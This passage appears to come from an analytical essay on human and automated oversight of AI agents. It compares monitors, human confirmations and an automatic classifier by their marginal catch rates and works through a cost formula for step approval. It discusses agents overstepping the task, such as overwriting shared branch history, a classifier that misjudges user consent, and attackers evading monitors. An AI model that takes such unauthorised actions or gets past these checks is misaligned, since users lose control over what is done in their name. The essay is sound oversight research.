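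The comparison can fail when an earlier step has made a permitted action harmful, as with the raw invoices sent to the auditor. A good log may be enough here too. The monitor behind Hossain and colleagues' display tracks where each file's contents came from. They also let it block any action that broke the user's instructions or that it couldn't assess. Harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one agent, and from 58 to 7 on another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

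The monitor detected 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps. It detected 38% without the user's instructions and 64% with an incomplete log. The agents ran on small models and the researchers scripted the test cases, so a determined attacker might evade the monitor more often. Still, much of what a reviewer might hope to learn from the agent's reasoning was available from the user's instructions and a reliable log.

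### The marginal catch rate

How much a safeguard adds depends on the others already in place. Its marginal catch rate is the share of harmful actions missed by all other safeguards that it stops:

m = harmful actions that only the new safeguard stops / harmful actions that all the others miss

Anthropic's study of hired testers, each of whom saw one dangerous command, provides the numbers to calculate this for confirmations.

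| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed, a marginal catch rate of 5.2%. Requiring commands to pass both checks would have stopped 943 of the dangerous ones (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for auto mode alone. With only six catches, the true marginal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, which is still below the testers' overall rate of 13.6%.

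If the testers' misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. They caught fewer, probably because a command that looks harmless to a model tends to look harmless to a person too. Overlap like this can remove most of a safeguard's value. Two safeguards that each catch 90% of harmful actions will together stop 99% if their misses are unrelated, but only 90% if they miss the same actions.

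A company can also create the overlap by having reviewers read only what its automatic monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of internal agent activity a week, and that people read about 50 of those. Reviewers who work this way can separate real problems from false alarms, but they can't find anything the monitors missed, so their marginal catch rate is zero however good their judgment is.

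The 5.2% figure covers only confirmations of single commands. No published study appears to report a marginal catch rate for step approval.

The closest evidence comes from Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. The most common answer in groups of three people was right 62.5% of the time overall, and 36.7% of the time on the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. The score on those questions is again lower than the overall score, but much higher than the testers' 5.2%. The 36.7% and 5.2% aren't directly comparable, partly because Shi and colleagues chose tasks that models found hard.

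People's errors also correlated less with a model's errors (0.41) than two models' errors did with each other (0.60), where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. However, when people could see candidate answers from Sonnet, their accuracy was only 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong. A reviewer should therefore probably make a first judgement before seeing the result of an automatic check.

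Without assistance, people correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. This is encouraging for step approval, but it's an overall score. Calculating a marginal catch rate requires their score on just the plans that other safeguards had let through.

People may add more when the question is whether something is worth doing. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) covers reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. In 109 of 139 cases reviewed by both a person and an AI, the person raised at least one substantive concern that the AI had missed. People also overruled the AI on 13 proposed changes because an instruction was trivial or went too far. Most of these concerns were presumably not about serious harm. But a plan is also a set of written instructions, so reviewers might object to similar things in it.

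A study of step approval could adapt a method from *ReplayRCA* (2026). In that paper, an AI overseer can let each irreversible action in an agent's run proceed or replace it, but it can intervene only once. The scoring penalises both letting a mistake through and breaking a run that would have succeeded. Researchers could mix harmful actions that every other safeguard had missed with many harmless ones, then show some reviewers a well-worded confirmation and others the same confirmation with the agent's reasoning. The difference in catch rates between the two groups would measure what the reasoning adds.

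### When the extra catches are worth the cost

A high marginal catch rate doesn't by itself justify a safeguard. In the file-access test, Jing and colleagues also calculated the effect of letting a second model veto requests that the best model had allowed. The veto would have removed the only wrong approval, a marginal catch rate of 100%, but it would also have refused 171 lawful requests. Letting the best model veto the weakest model's approvals would have removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and refused only 8 lawful requests.

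Step approval is worth its cost when the harm it prevents per step exceeds the cost of reviewing a step plus the cost of wrongly refusing good ones:

p × s × m × H > c + (1 − p) × g × L

The values below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the calculation, not measurements.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of steps that use an unacceptable means | 1 in 1,000 |
| s | Share of those that other safeguards miss | 20% |
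| m | Marginal catch rate of step approval | 30% |
| H | Average harm from one such step | To be found |
| c | Cost of reviewing one step | $0.50 (30 seconds at $60 an hour) |
| g | Share of good steps that the reviewer refuses | 2% |
| L | Cost of refusing one good step | $5 |

In 10,000 steps, 10 would use unacceptable means. The other safeguards would miss two of these, and the reviewer would catch an average of 0.6 of those two. Reviewing would cost $5,000 and the refusals about $1,000, for a total of about $6,000. Step approval would pay for itself if the average bad step did more than about $10,000 of harm.

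The result is very sensitive to the marginal catch rate. If it were 5.2%, as for the testers' confirmations, the average harm would have to exceed about $58,000. Refusals have a smaller but still meaningful effect here. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people refused about 6 percentage points more legitimate requests with the fullest display than with a short prompt. If the reviewer in this example refused 6% of good steps instead of 2%, the threshold would rise to about $13,300.

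Choosing which steps to review makes the biggest difference. Suppose a filter selects 500 of the 10,000 steps, including half of the bad ones that the other safeguards miss. The reviewer would catch 0.3 bad steps for about $300, so the threshold would fall to $1,000. Reviewing all 10,000 steps would catch twice as many bad ones at twenty times the cost.

It also makes more sense to do the calculation separately for each kind of action than to rely on average harm, because one bad step may do no harm and another may destroy a production database. Although its results favour auto mode, Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

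### Detecting a problem and authorising an action

In Anthropic's test, auto mode's classifier missed 17% of the real oversteps, mostly because it misjudged the user's consent rather than the danger. It sometimes treated a vague request, or the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session, as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

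Approval can serve two purposes that are easy to confuse. Detection means noticing that an action is dangerous or outside the task, and authorisation means giving permission for it. Anyone with enough information can detect a problem, including a model. But only someone with the right to decide can authorise an action, and for most of what an agent does, that person is the user. (There are exceptions. Only Maria can let the agent use her password, and a user can't waive a prohibition that the company has set.)

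Models can be good at applying permission that someone has already given. In another part of their study, Jing and colleagues kept the action the same and changed only the evidence of permission. For example, an agent may issue a refund while a manager's delegation is active, but not after the manager has withdrawn it. Two of the eight automatic checkers agreed with human experts on all 160 test cases. But if the user hasn't yet decided whether to allow an action, there is no permission for a checker to find, however accurate it is, so someone has to ask the user.

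People may give that permission too easily. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model decided which actions to refer to the user. It referred all seven that went beyond the task, but participants approved 46.1% of them. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. For example, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind. Other approvals look less considered. Participants who wrote their own rules received 56 prompts for actions they had said beforehand they would never allow, and they approved 24.

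A user can often authorise an action without approving any of the agent's reasoning. In auto mode, a request that names the exact action is enough. If an action is blocked, the user can say they intended it and let the agent try again, according to Anthropic's documentation. A well-worded confirmation could obtain the same permission: "This will overwrite the shared history of this branch. You asked only to clean up the PR. Go ahead?" The user can answer without knowing how the agent came to propose the overwrite.

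The reasoning matters when the user's answer depends on it. In the online shop's test, for example, the user needs to know what the agent thinks the shipping policy is. Even then, the prompt could include just the sentence about the policy instead of the whole trace.

The designer of a confirmation prompt has to know what information to include. For deletions, payments and changes to access rights, the designer can work out in advance that the user needs to know what the action affects, who owns it and whether anyone can undo it. If the agent uses a method nobody foresaw, the prompt may leave out the fact that would have changed the user's mind, and the user would have to find it in the agent's reasoning or ask.
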